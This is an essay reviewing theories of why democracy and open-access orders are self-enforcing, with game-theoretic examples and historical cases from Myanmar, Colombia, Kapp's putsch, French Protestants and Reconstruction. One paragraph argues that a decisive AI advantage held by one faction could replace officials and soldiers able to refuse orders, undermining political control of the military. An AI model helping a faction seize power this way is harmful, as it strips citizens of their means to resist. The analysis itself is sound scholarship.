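If both parties know how a fight would end, one could govern permanently without elections and pay the other a share that reflected its strength. Przeworski objects that no contract can cover everything a government will have to decide. Somebody must decide the rest, a power he calls residual control. A permanent ruler could use it to promote friendly generals or weaken the other side's newspapers, and after a few years would be strong enough to break the contract. The ruler can't credibly promise not to. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. If residual control changes hands, neither party holds it long enough to make itself unbeatable.

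Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turned Przeworski's 1991 argument into a formula and then argued that it doesn't explain elections. Let p be a party's chance of winning an election, q its chance of winning a fight, and α the fraction of the stock that fighting would destroy. Both parties prefer elections when

(1 − α)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − α)q + α.

For both parties to prefer elections to fighting, each party's chance of winning an election has to be close to its chance of winning a war. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the stock, a party with an even chance in a war must win between 40 and 60 per cent of elections, and a party with a 95 per cent chance must win at least 76 per cent.

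A weighted coin would do this better than voting, because the parties could set its bias to match the military odds. A rota would also do better than voting. Fearon adds that if the parties dislike risk and can divide the stock, they would do better still to let one of them manage the government and share out the proceeds. He finds elections "bizarrely elaborate" if all they do is randomise. Przeworski's point about residual control is a good reason for the parties to alternate, but a coin or a rota would also make them do so.

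### Voting as a count of fighters

Przeworski argues that voting shows each side how strong the other is, and he calls it "flexing muscles". If people are about equally strong, or equally armed, the party with more voters could also field more fighters. The losers learn that they would probably lose a war, and the winners learn how many people would resist if they took too much or cancelled the next election. Dictators get no such count, and Przeworski says they need secret police to learn how much resistance they would face. The French mathematician Condorcet explained majority rule in a similar way in 1785, arguing that for the sake of peace, authority had to lie where the force was. Przeworski rejects the idea that people obey a result because taking part obliges them to, and says he knows of no evidence that participation has this effect.

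He cautions, however, that once fighting becomes a job for professionals with technical equipment, the larger side is no longer necessarily the stronger one. An election then doesn't show who would win a fight, though it still shows who would be angry and about what.

Suppose one of the two parties gains the loyalty of a modern army. It would now win a fight with probability 0.95 and suffer only 0.5 in damage, so fighting is worth 9 to it (0.95 × 10 − 0.5). Voters are as evenly divided as before. Democracy is worth at most 5.1 to this party, even just after it wins an election, so the party stops holding elections. The other party would win a war with probability 0.05, which is worth 0.5 before subtracting damage, and it can't make the army's party regret the decision.

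More generous terms don't fully solve the problem. If the strong party also wins 95 per cent of elections, and winners take 0.95, it can expect 0.905 a year on average. Before any given vote, democracy is then worth 9.05 to it, slightly more than the 9 it expects from a fight, so it would agree to hold elections. After a victory, democracy is worth 9.1 and the party has no reason to fight. But after a defeat it is worth only 8.2, so the party sends in the army.

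| Case | Value after a win | Value after a loss | Value of a fight | What the party does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even votes, even force, winner takes 0.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | Obeys, and holds elections |
| Even votes, superior force, winner takes 0.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 | Stops holding elections |
| Superior votes and force, winner takes 0.95 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | Accepts wins, rejects a loss |

The last case isn't a democracy by Przeworski's definition, since the strong party never loses an election and leaves office. It would accept defeat only if the terms left it about 0.61 of the stock even in years when its opponents held office, so the opponents would win elections without gaining control of much.

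Myanmar's generals tried something like this. Their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, enough to block any amendment. In February 2021, three months after the army's party lost an election badly, the generals took power back by force. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois 2026) argues that formal veto rights are not enough to protect an old elite. It describes transitions started by dictators as power-sharing arrangements in which the old elite keeps actual control.

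### Why rich democracies last

In 1999, Przeworski reported that democracies in countries with incomes below $1,000 a head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices, had an expected life of about eight years. Their risk of collapse was roughly one in eight each year. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the expected life was 18 years. The richest country in which democracy had ever fallen was Argentina, at $6,055 a head in 1976. Other factors also mattered, though less than income. Parliamentary democracies had an expected life of 72 years and presidential ones 21, and he suspected this was because incumbent presidents were too hard to beat.

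The coin toss doesn't explain these figures, because a richer country is a bigger prize for whoever seizes it. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski, 2005) gives a model that does. Parties propose how much income to redistribute, an election decides between them, and then each party either complies or starts a struggle for dictatorship. The model assumes that extra income is worth less to people the more they already have, and that everyone is physically less safe under a dictatorship. As a country gets richer, the extra income a party's supporters could seize matters less to them, but the danger of living under a dictatorship remains.

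For instance, suppose that doubling a poor man's income adds 50 points to his well-being, that doubling the income of a man ten times richer adds 5, and that losing the protection of elections takes away 10 points from either. The poor man would gamble on a dictatorship that was likely enough to double his income. The rich man wouldn't want one even if he were certain to be on the winning side. The example requires the value of extra money to fall quickly enough that doubling an income adds less to a rich man's well-being than to a poor man's. If it added the same to both, wealth would make no difference to their choice.

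Fearon objects to the assumption about safety. If elected governments can commit not to abuse people and dictators can't, then elections work by holding rulers to account, and the model should explain how. Otherwise it explains democracy by assuming that people prefer it. The link with income, which Traversa (2016) calls one of the strongest regularities in political science, also has rival explanations. Some scholars attribute it to how wealth is distributed, others to culture.

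The $6,055 record, now decades old, probably no longer stands. Thailand's army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, when the country was about as rich as Argentina had been in 1976, or somewhat richer. Much richer democracies have survived open attempts to overthrow them. The United States inaugurated the winner of the 2020 election two weeks after the attack on the Capitol. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, and South Koreans elected his successor the following June. Wealth still makes the violent overthrow of a democracy unlikely, but no level of income rules it out.

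A count of coups also misses governments that keep holding elections but tilt them in their own favor, as Viktor Orbán's did in Hungary after 2010. By Przeworski's minimal standard, a country remains a democracy as long as its rulers can lose an election and leave office. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that is possible until it happens.

### Getting citizens to resist together

Przeworski treats each party as a unit that can decide to fight. But most citizens are not organised to fight, so a ruler can mistreat them one group at a time. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In his model, a ruler respects limits when two groups would both rebel if he violated the rights of either.

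Suppose a ruler can take 4 units a year from one of two groups and give 1 of them to the other. Each group loses 1 unit if it resists, and the ruler falls and returns what he took only if both resist. If he takes from group A, A can't defeat him alone. It needs help from B, which would have to give up its bribe of 1 and lose another 1 by resisting.

B's decision depends on whom it expects the ruler to rob next. If a ruler who gets away with robbing A would then rob each group half the time, B would lose an average of 1.5 a year from next year on. At the discount used earlier, that is a loss of 13.5, so B does better to spend 2 to prevent it. If B expects the ruler to rob only A, letting it happen brings B 1 a year, worth 10 in all, and B doesn't resist. So a group can lose its rights while everyone else keeps theirs, if the others never expect to be robbed themselves. Lewis's loose treaty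 had the same weakness where one faction was plainly and permanently weak.

Weingast applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Tories had put up with the crown's attacks on their Whig rivals, but when James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him. Afterwards Parliament listed what a king could not do, which gave the parties a shared idea of when to act against one.

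A written constitution can help in this way even though it can't force anyone to do anything. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a family of theories in which law works as a focal point, a publicly known standard that lets people respond in the same way without consulting one another. In their own account, ordinary people withdraw cooperation from those who break the rules, and they predict that this works only if the rules are clear, stable, public and general. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that lasting constitutions lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and elites. In the coin toss, that means a smaller share for the winner. Przeworski concluded from his income model that constitutions aren't necessary for this, because parties limit redistribution by themselves when going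 further would provoke a fight.

Most constitutions fail to keep losers obeying and winners holding elections. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. The American constitution is an exception. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that it was self-enforcing by about 1800, apart from the issue of slavery. Slavery is a large qualification, because enslaved people were in the position of group A, and the free citizens who upheld one another's rights generally did not uphold the rights of the enslaved.

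### What an election date is for

Weingast's model makes the need for elections harder to explain. If citizens can threaten a revolt large enough to make a ruler hold a vote, they could use the same threat to demand good government directly. Fearon raises this problem for Przeworski's theory, and for theories in which the rich extend the vote to the poor to prevent a revolution. His solution depends on what citizens can observe.

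In Fearon's model, a ruler divides revenue among many citizens each year and keeps the rest. Protesting is a burden on each citizen who takes part, whether or not it succeeds, and the ruler falls only if enough people protest at once. When everyone can see what everyone else received, citizens can coordinate on rising up whenever the ruler takes too much, though they may also all stay home because each expects the others to. If each citizen sees only his own share, a farmer who loses his subsidy can't tell whether the ruler has taken from thousands of people or only from him. Fearon shows that if small protests also go unnoticed by the public, citizens can't build up a believable threat, and the ruler keeps everything.

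Citizens may disagree about whether the government has done well, but if it cancels a scheduled election or stuffs the ballot boxes in plain view, they all know it, and each can expect the others to know it too. An election result also adds up what citizens have separately noticed about their own lives, so each learns how many others are unhappy.

Elections also prevent some pointless revolts. Citizens often judge a government by how well off they are, which depends partly on luck. If they could remove a ruler only by revolting, they would sometimes have to revolt against an honest one after a bad harvest, because otherwise a dishonest one could always blame the weather. With elections, an unlucky ruler leaves after losing the vote because everyone expects a revolt if he stays. This also explains better than the coin toss why winners hold another election, since cancelling it would give their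 opponents a clear signal to revolt together.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), the published version of the paper, considers how this can fail when fraud is too subtle for people to agree that it happened. A ruler may still prefer to commit to fair elections if organisations in society can observe and announce how discontented people are, because he would otherwise face occasional, damaging rebellions. Foreign observers can supply some of the missing information. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Marinov and Hyde 2014) argues that reputable observers make it easier for citizens to act together against real fraud and harder for losers to claim fraud that did not happen, and finds that patterns of protest after elections fit this account.

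The other danger is that a faction in power may have the army behind it and choose war when the voters reject it. Its opponents could offer to compensate it for leaving office, but they might not keep that promise once in power. Fearon returns to Przeworski's mechanism here, arguing that the faction is more willing to leave if it could win a later election. Giving it that chance, however, weakens voters' control over their governments.

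Rulers may worry more about their own colleagues than about revolt by citizens. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2014) points out that dictators fall to their colleagues more often. In the paper's model, elections give ambitious insiders a chance to lead without the risk of staging a coup. A leader who ignores a defeat can stay in office, but voters never support him again. He can then no longer offer his colleagues a turn through elections, and has to rule in fear of them from then on. Citizens never revolt in this model, so only a small elite has the capacity to resist.

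### When evenly matched parties fight

If losers obey because they might win next time, democracy should be safest where the parties are closely matched. Przeworski found some evidence for this, since democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of legislative seats. Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, argue that this reasoning considers a party's chances in elections but leaves out its chances in a fight, which the same support also improves.

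The paper begins with two former British colonies where people voted largely along ethnic lines. In Guyana, which became independent in 1966, East Indians made up about half of the population, so either side could hope to win. In Mauritius, which became independent two years later, they made up about 70 per cent, so their opponents had little hope of winning. Yet Guyana became a one-party state under Forbes Burnham, while Mauritius stayed democratic. The paper acknowledges that two countries could differ for many reasons.

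In the model, a small party does better in elections than its support would suggest, and worse in war. It can promise voters a lot because it will probably never have to keep those promises. In a war, people desert the side they expect to lose, since the winners can punish those who backed it. A small party therefore has good reason to stick to elections. If fighting would be destructive enough, neither party starts a war, however support is divided. If it would be less destructive, democracy may survive only where one party dominates. For some parameter values, democracy survives only where support is balanced, and the larger party starts the fight where it is not.

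They looked for evidence in La Violencia, the war between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives that began in 1946 and killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people. For 755 municipalities, they measured how close the 1946 presidential vote was and whether historians or a government commission had recorded deaths in fighting between the parties from 1946 to 1950. About 24 per cent of municipalities had such deaths, and they were more likely where the vote was closer. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of competition was associated with a rise of more than 6 percentage points in the probability of deaths. The link remained after they controlled for geography, literacy, coffee growing, earlier land disputes and differences between regions.

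Chacón and his colleagues call the evidence tentative, because something they didn't measure might have produced both close votes and killing. Violence also varied with which party dominated. Compared with municipalities where Conservatives had at least 80 per cent of the vote, violence was 23 percentage points more likely in competitive ones and 14 points more likely where Liberals had that share. A Conservative had just won the presidency and his government was replacing Liberal officials, so strongly Liberal towns may have had their own reasons to fight, or to expect an attack. The parties were also fighting for control of the country, and the municipal data show only where people killed each other once national politics had broken down. They don't show that evenly balanced countries lose their democracies, so the result is compatible with Przeworski's national figures.

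It is harder to reconcile with the two-group model's rule that terms must match strength. Two equal parties that each win half of the elections seem to meet that rule perfectly.

Including voters in the calculation resolves the puzzle. Evenly matched parties have to outbid each other for votes, so most of the stock goes to the public. Suppose competition leaves each party 0.2 of it on average and gives voters 0.6. If each party would lose 0.2 by fighting, a fight is worth 0.3 to either of them (0.5 − 0.2), so both prefer fighting to elections. Now suppose one party has nine-tenths of the strength. It can win an election without promising voters much, so it keeps 0.75, while the weak party gets 0.05. A fight is worth 0.7 to the strong party and less than nothing to the weak one, so both prefer elections. The rule still holds, but it applies to the shares kept by those who can start a war,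 and those shares are smaller when elections are close. In the formula of Chacón and colleagues, a party certain to win can expect up to four times as much from democracy as one with an even chance, although it wins only twice as often.

The terms in Colombia had also stopped matching the parties' strength. Liberals had a majority in 65 per cent of the municipalities, but they split their vote between two candidates in 1946 and lost the presidency. After an assassin killed the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948, the Conservative president declared a state of siege and soon closed Congress. By 1950 the violence was so bad that the Liberals didn't put up a candidate, and they had little reason to wait for another election.

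The two parties made peace in 1957 and 1958 through a pact called the National Front. They agreed to alternate the presidency and divide public offices equally for sixteen years, whatever the voters decided. This arrangement was close to the rota that Fearon thought would suit two such parties better than elections. The pact restored civilian government, although guerrilla violence continued in the countryside.

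## How do armed elites come to accept open competition?

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives ended their war by dividing the public offices between them and keeping everyone else out. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that most societies have kept the peace in roughly this way since farming began. In what they call a limited-access order, several groups can fight, no government is strong enough to disarm them all, and each group has privileges it would lose by fighting. In an open-access order, anyone may form an organisation and compete for wealth or office, and the state holds the weapons under political control. *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast 2009), an essay drawn from the book, dates the change from one order to the other to the past century or two. The change is hard to explain because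 powerful people had to give up both their privileges and their private armies.

### How privileges keep the peace

Wallis (2011), in *Politics, Economics, and Violence*, imagines two people of ordinary strength who belong to different groups. Neither can dominate his own group alone, but if they agree to help each other, each can take control of his group's land and labour. Each is now the most dangerous person the other knows. But both estates produce less in wartime, and each man can see how much the other would lose by attacking, so within limits each can believe the other will keep the peace.

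A real ruling coalition includes bishops, merchants and officials as well as soldiers. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) explains that the coalition gets its rents, the economists' term for extra income that comes from a privilege, by keeping outsiders out of activities such as trade, worship and education. Above all, only members can form organisations that the courts will support.

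Protection in such a society depends on belonging to the right group. In an example Wallis takes from the economic historian Avner Greif, if someone in Hamburg cheated a merchant from Genoa, the Genoese guild seized the goods of Hamburg merchants in Genoa. A trader neither guild recognised had no such protection. Similarly, a religious minority is fairly safe if it has a place in the coalition, but otherwise it depends on the coalition's permission. Wallis thinks that even a strong government couldn't replace these arrangements with one law for everybody, because equal treatment would abolish the rents that stop the powerful from fighting.

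### The double balance

The peace lasts only if each group's share of the privileges matches its capacity for violence. North, Wallis and Weingast call this match the double balance. It extends the two-group model's rule, that the terms of peace must match each side's strength, to a whole ruling class.

Suppose lords A and B each draw 100 a year from their lands. A war would permanently destroy a quarter of their combined income and leave the other 150 to the winner. At even odds each expects 75 a year from a war, so both keep the peace. Then A hires enough soldiers to raise his chance of winning to 90 per cent. War is now worth 135 a year to him, so he will keep the peace only if he gets at least that much. B expects only 15 from a war, so he would do better to give A 35 of his 100 a year than to fight. But B may not believe how strong A has become, or may fear that A will soon demand more.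 North and colleagues say that any shock to the distribution of force, including a new technology, can set off this kind of renegotiation, which sometimes ends in war.

Whether A attacks B depends on where he found the money for his soldiers. If it came from a port that earns him 60 a year and that a war would close, peace is worth 160 to him and war still only 135, so he leaves B alone. A fortified silver mine would give him no such reason to keep the peace, because it earns 60 in war and peace alike. Wallis argues that, in general, only rents that violence or a breakdown of cooperation would reduce help to hold a coalition together. Other new wealth can break it up, because the group that has it may try to rearrange the coalition in its own favour.

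Outsiders often learn how a coalition works only when it comes under strain. When Egypt's police failed to put down the protests of early 2011, the army reconsidered its support for President Hosni Mubarak, and he fell. Wallis says both that the uprising removed Mubarak and that the coalition removed him in response to it. The army kept its place in the coalition after Mubarak lost his, and in 2013 it overthrew an elected president, Mohamed Morsi. In Libya the coalition split, and a civil war followed.

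Wallis also sees this fragility in national income figures. In data for 180 countries from 1950 to 2008, the poorest countries grew faster in their good years than rich countries without much oil (5.4 per cent against 3.8). But they also shrank faster in their bad years (5.4 per cent against 2.3), and 44 per cent of their years were bad. Broken bargains among elites could produce this pattern, but so could droughts and falling export prices.

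The double balance is hard to test. Gray (2016), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, criticizes the theory for treating the threat of violence and actual violence as the same thing, which makes it hard to say how much violence a country has. A country may be at peace because its groups' privileges match their strength, or because a strong group has not yet pressed its claim.

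### Three doorstep conditions

Newcomers compete away a coalition's rents, so its members normally want to keep them out. North and his colleagues think elites let newcomers compete only after making their dealings with one another more regular. They name three conditions that bring a society to the doorstep of open access.

One is the rule of law for elites. In 1469 the Duke of Norfolk wanted Caister Castle, which the Paston family claimed under a disputed will, so he besieged and took it. English landowners then needed armed supporters as well as a good legal title to keep their land. Two centuries later they could usually rely on the courts. An act of 1660 had also put most of the land that nobles and gentry held from the Crown by military tenure on the same legal terms.

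Another condition is that organisations can outlive their members. Early investors in England's East India Company put money into single voyages or fixed-term ventures, then withdrew it. From 1657 the company had a permanent stock, and investors who wanted to leave sold their shares. North and colleagues point out that such a company needs a state that also outlives its rulers, because a king can't bind his successors. They add that a share is worth more if the buyer's rights don't depend on whether he is an earl or a freeholder. Elite shareholders therefore had a selfish reason to want one law for all shareholders, and then to extend it to wealthy buyers outside the elite.

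The last condition is consolidated political control of the military, and the British navy illustrates it. Of the nearly 200 ships that faced the Spanish Armada in 1588, only 34 belonged to the queen. Private owners supplied most of the others, and Francis Drake left his station one night to capture a Spanish ship as a prize. Over the next century the state built its own fleet. From 1677 candidates for lieutenant had to pass an examination, and after the revolution of 1688 the navy depended on money that Parliament voted each year. Admirals did not own fleets that they could take over to a rival, and the king could not pay for a fleet alone. Control must be political as well as consolidated, because a single faction that seized every ship would also have consolidated the country's naval force.

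Weingast has drawn attention to the role of violence in Adam Smith's account of the end of feudalism. According to Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776), great lords had fed crowds of armed followers because they had little else to spend their harvests on. When trade brought luxuries, the lords bought these for themselves, dismissed their followers, and could no longer defy the king. Smith thought that neither the lords nor the merchants had intended this.

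*The Violence Trap* (Cox, North and Weingast, 2019) offers a more general reason. Weingast explained in a talk at King's College London that fighting seriously disrupts a complex economy and that the profits of such an economy are hard to confiscate, so war does more damage and brings the winner less. The trap is that a country usually needs open access to develop a complex economy, but opening access isn't safe until it has one.

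A society on the doorstep need not go further, and it may turn back. North and colleagues place Germany on the doorstep in 1913 and describe it as much more closed under the Nazis. In the United States, most white men could vote by the 1830s. Until then, state legislatures had usually granted corporate charters one at a time, often to their friends. After the economic crisis of the 1840s, voters in the northern states had enough power to get general laws that let anyone who met the requirements form a corporation.

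### Why open access lasts

Politicians and business owners in an open-access order still want lasting privileges, but North and colleagues argue that competition keeps frustrating their efforts to get them. A privilege for one group takes opportunities away from others, who already belong to companies, churches, unions and parties that can campaign against it. Organisations without a political purpose can campaign too. A trade association that sets technical standards, for example, already has members, money and a mailing list when a government threatens its industry.

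Economic competition also protects political competition. A government that decides who gets a bank loan or a business licence can ruin the donors and newspapers that support the opposition. When new firms keep appearing without the government's permission, it can't easily buy or crush them all. Elections alone don't provide this protection. In some limited-access orders, a district that votes for the opposition may lose its water supply or rubbish collection, so people vote for a government they would like to remove.

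The economist Kling, in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, considers America's open-access order robust because Americans are not going to ban whole classes of people from political or economic competition. But an order can count as open while excluding many people. North and colleagues think competition can sustain itself if about a third of the population has full rights. The northern states that opened incorporation in the 1840s denied the vote to women and, in most cases, to black men. Competition protects those who can already organise, and they may have little reason to let anyone else in.

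### Resistance without weapons

Few citizens of open-access orders have weapons that would matter against an army. In the two-group model, citizens with a 5 per cent chance of beating the army can safely hold half the stock only if the rulers' losses from suppressing them would be at least 0.45. Nearly all their power to resist must therefore come from organised refusal: strikes, unpaid taxes, money moved abroad, and officials who won't carry out orders.

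Organised refusal to cooperate can defeat an armed takeover. In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing volunteers marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Army commanders declined to fire on the brigade, and the elected government fled. The unions then held a general strike that stopped transport and cut off power. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up after four days. Twelve years later another chancellor, Franz von Papen, deposed the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. This time the unions didn't strike, partly because more than five million Germans were out of work and employers could easily have replaced strikers.

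Kapp needed clerks, bankers and railway workers, who knew he needed them, and he lacked an army willing to force them back to work. Unarmed citizens are in much greater danger when soldiers are willing to shoot, as Mubarak's fall and Libya's civil war both suggest. The citizens' safety therefore depends on government employees whom the government needs and who are able to refuse orders.

This changes the meaning of mutual vulnerability, which in a limited-access order exists between armed groups. In an open-access order, rulers are instead vulnerable to the people who do their work, and the public is safe only while enough of those people are unwilling to act against it.

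Soldiers also need a reason to obey a constitution rather than an ambitious general. Wallis's general answer is that guardians guard one another. An officer's career depends on several organisations that would suffer if he broke the rules, and none of them can protect him from all the rest. But he was describing coalitions in which each organisation has some force or income of its own. If one army has all the weapons, the other organisations can threaten its pay and supplies, but they can't fight it. North and colleagues think political control of the military has become harder to achieve since the mid-twentieth century, when secure borders left many armies in Latin America and Africa with a mainly domestic role, but they say explaining why will take more research.

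### Who built the organisations?

North, Wallis and Weingast credit open access mostly to elites, who founded powerful organisations and later found it useful to admit others. Several historians and economists disagree. In *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) first object that North and his co-authors assume people who command armed followers want to join the ruling coalition, when some would do better outside it as warlords.

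Suppose a district produces 100 sacks of grain when the coalition takes 60 per cent, and 180 when it takes 40 per cent. Cutting the tax raises the coalition's income from 60 sacks to 72. But a warlord who raids a similar district takes everything, so his haul rises from 100 to 180. Coalition members fight together and therefore hold more land than warlords do, but lower taxes still make leaving more tempting. In the model of van Bavel and his colleagues, armed men switch sides until coalition members and warlords earn the same. Societies then tend to have either a strong coalition with high taxes or lower taxes and many warlords, and producers lose heavily in both cases.

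Organisations can break this deadlock. Those that elites form help the coalition fight warlords, while guilds, villages and towns put part of the harvest or the workshop's income out of reach of anyone with an army. People produce more when they can keep more, so at first even the coalition's income rises, but past a certain point it falls because too little remains to take. This could explain why lords put up with independent towns for a time and later stopped.

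Van Bavel and colleagues also think the book dates the important changes too late. It places the transition in Britain and the United States by about 1850 and in France by 1880, after a gradual development among elites from the sixteenth century on. But merchants, craftsmen and peasants had been founding thousands of guilds and self-governing towns since the eleventh century. These bodies had their own courts, and from the thirteenth century towns in the Low Countries sold perpetual annuities, which buyers would hardly have wanted unless they expected the towns to last. Guilds and towns bargained over taxes with boycotts and strikes, and sometimes fought. In 1302 Flemish militias from guilds, towns and villages defeated a French royal army that included 2,500 knights at the Battle of the Golden Spurs.

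According to recent estimates, incomes in medieval Europe grew most in Italy and the Low Countries, where such bodies were strongest. That fits the argument, but rich towns could also better afford to defend their independence, so wealth may have strengthened these bodies too.

This correction simplifies the early history for the vulnerability account. Medieval townspeople won concessions because they could refuse to pay and, if necessary, fight, so their success isn't evidence that people can defend such rights without arms. Van Bavel and his colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that unions, cooperatives and mutual insurers played a similar part in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. These later organisations generally had no militias, so their case is closer to the Berlin strike than to the Golden Spurs.

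Gray's related complaint is that the theory gives ordinary people almost no role except as a mob that elites can hire. She also finds it strange that a book about violence barely covers the French Revolution, colonial conquest or the world wars. North and his colleagues reply that such upheavals often leave the underlying order intact and change only who holds the privileges. Egypt after 2011 supports their reply. But revolutions and wars can also destroy or disarm a privileged class, and the transition to open access is the part of the theory that most needs explaining. Gray also argues that the open-access order is an idealised free market against which every poor country looks deficient. Rich countries do have powerful lobbies and protected industries, but the theory needs only the weaker claim that no government in such a country can decide which organisations may exist.

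### When one group controls a new source of force

The medieval towns eventually lost much of their independence. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, changes in weapons and tactics gave western European princes who could pay for large armies an advantage over the towns. Van Bavel and colleagues don't think these changes had to strengthen states everywhere. French and Spanish armies defeated the towns of northern Italy and put them under royal rule. Elsewhere town leaders joined the dominant elite. Economies stagnated where this went furthest, but the towns didn't regain their freedom.

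The double balance implies that a group with sole control of a new source of force will demand privileges to match it. Its rivals can grant them or fight, and they have good reason to grant them if they expect to lose. The group is restrained by the income it would lose in a conflict, so rulers who need little from their own people are less restrained. North and colleagues mention Equatorial Guinea and Mobutu Sese Seko's Congo, where rulers could sell oil or minerals abroad and bank the proceeds there without even a working finance ministry. If a weapon spreads beyond one group, North and colleagues expect more violence rather than more openness, because people outside the elite can then challenge the elite by force.

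A decisive AI advantage could endanger an open-access order by weakening political control of the military. A new weapon changes little if it depends on the same parliamentary votes and the same sort of soldiers and officials as the old ones. It changes much more if one faction controls it and it replaces people who could have refused an order. Companies, unions and opposition parties would keep their legal rights at first, but they could no longer deter the faction from violating them. The theory then predicts a return to limited access, in which the faction decides who may organise and compete.

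## Has toleration ended when one side lost the power to resist?

If toleration rests on each side's capacity to resist, a group that loses that capacity should later lose its rights. This happened to French Protestants and Black southerners, but not at once. French Protestants gave up their last fortified towns in 1629, and the crown banned their worship 56 years later. Black southerners lost the protection of federal soldiers in 1877, and southern states began rewriting their constitutions to disenfranchise them more than a decade later. In other cases, a side that seemed strong enough to crush its rivals left them alone. It may have done so on principle, or because suppression would have hurt it in ways an outsider doesn't notice.

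### French Protestants without their fortresses

The Edict of Nantes ended four decades of civil war in 1598 by letting Protestants worship publicly in a mostly Catholic kingdom. Henry IV signed a separate warrant that let them stay armed. According to Souriac (2009), in *Une solution armée de coexistence*, the king agreed to pay Protestant garrisons in 80 towns for eight years. He let other towns and individuals keep their own walls and guards, which brought the total to nearly 500 places. (Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* gives lower figures of 150 places of refuge, 51 with garrisons.) The Protestant historian Élie Benoist later wrote that his side had insisted on this because princes who obeyed Rome kept their word only to those they feared.

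Peace then weakened the towns' will to fight. Castres, a prosperous Protestant stronghold of 6,000 people in the south, had Catholic neighbours it wanted to keep. In 1621 the town and the communities around it swore that wherever one faith was stronger, it would protect the other. When the Duke of Rohan led Protestant revolts in the 1620s, Castres followed him reluctantly, and in 1628 one of his officers had to storm the town to get its support. In the west, most strongholds submitted to Louis XIII almost as soon as he arrived in 1621. Souriac concludes that the coexistence the fortresses had made possible left them less ready for war.

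La Rochelle, the strongest Protestant port, surrendered in October 1628 after a royal siege of more than a year, during which hunger killed most of its people. Under the Peace of Alès in June 1629, the Protestants gave up their remaining fortresses and their political assemblies but kept the right to worship. They now had permission toleration, which the crown could withdraw.

Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in October 1685. Until then the crown had practical reasons to wait. Van der Linden (2022), in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, argues that Louis could not force the Protestants to convert while he was fighting abroad without risking a second front at home. A treaty in 1678 and a truce in 1684 removed that danger. Musée protestant's *Protestantism under the rule of the Edict of Nantes* notes that the pressure on Protestants had also eased when the king sided with Protestant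 princes against the Habsburgs. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Louis XIV and the Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, a royal declaration recognised the Protestants' loyalty in 1652, during a revolt by French nobles.

The two-group model shows how a foreign war can protect a minority that would almost certainly lose a fight. Suppose the Protestants have a 5 per cent chance of winning. If the crown would lose 0.05 by crushing them in peacetime, the most they can safely hold is 0.10 of the stock. If it would lose 0.5 in wartime, because a foreign enemy would take advantage, they can safely hold 0.55.

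War explains only part of the delay. France was at peace with its main rivals from 1659 to 1667, and Louis, who began to govern in person in 1661, left the edict in place. His memoirs from this period describe a slower plan, which was to put no new pressure on the Protestants, grant them nothing more, and apply the existing promises as narrowly as "justice and propriety" allowed. Some respect for his predecessors' promises may have restrained him, but he also expected the number of Protestants to shrink without force.

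Louis became harsher in the 1680s. From 1681 his officials lodged soldiers in Protestant homes until the owners converted. In 1683 some Protestants in Languedoc armed themselves, and royal troops massacred around 4,000 people. Van der Linden thinks this defiance helped convince Louis that he needed more radical measures. A group's resistance may therefore alarm a ruler without being strong enough to deter him.

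Suppression harmed France in several ways. By 1700 about 150,000 of its 730,000 Protestants had fled, although recent historians think the economic damage was limited. The persecution helped to unite Protestant powers in an alliance against France, and Protestant rebels in the southern mountains fought on until 1710. Louis had announced in 1685 that most Protestants had already converted, so he may not have foreseen much of this harm, and harm he didn't foresee could not have deterred him.

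Van der Linden also emphasises motives rooted in the rival memories of the civil wars that Catholics and Protestants had passed down. By the 1660s both sides were citing old massacres to demand retribution. These memories help explain why many Catholics wanted the edict gone, while the end of the foreign wars helps explain when it was revoked.

A Protestant born in the year of the Peace of Alès could worship legally until age 56, though with fewer rights as time went on. The delay mattered a great deal to that person. But although Hume thought a sense of duty could outlive the interest behind it, no such duty towards Protestants grew strong enough in two generations to protect them.

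### Black voters after 1877

Black southerners' power to resist came largely from the federal government. In 1867, two years after the American Civil War, Congress put ten southern states under military rule and required them to let Black men vote. The army registered more than 700,000 Black voters, who helped to elect Republican state governments. Freed people also had some power of their own, since they were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi and planters needed their labour. But few owned land, and white paramilitary groups were usually better armed. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, one such group killed dozens of Black men, many of whom had already surrendered.

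Northern voters grew tired of sending soldiers. In April 1877 President Rutherford Hayes ordered the troops protecting the South's last two Republican governments back to their barracks, and both governments fell.

In most southern states, a majority of black men still voted in the presidential election of 1880. White Democrats controlled the results through fraud and violence but had not yet changed the law, partly because Congress might intervene again. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections. The Senate dropped it in January 1891, and in 1894 Congress repealed most of the existing protections.

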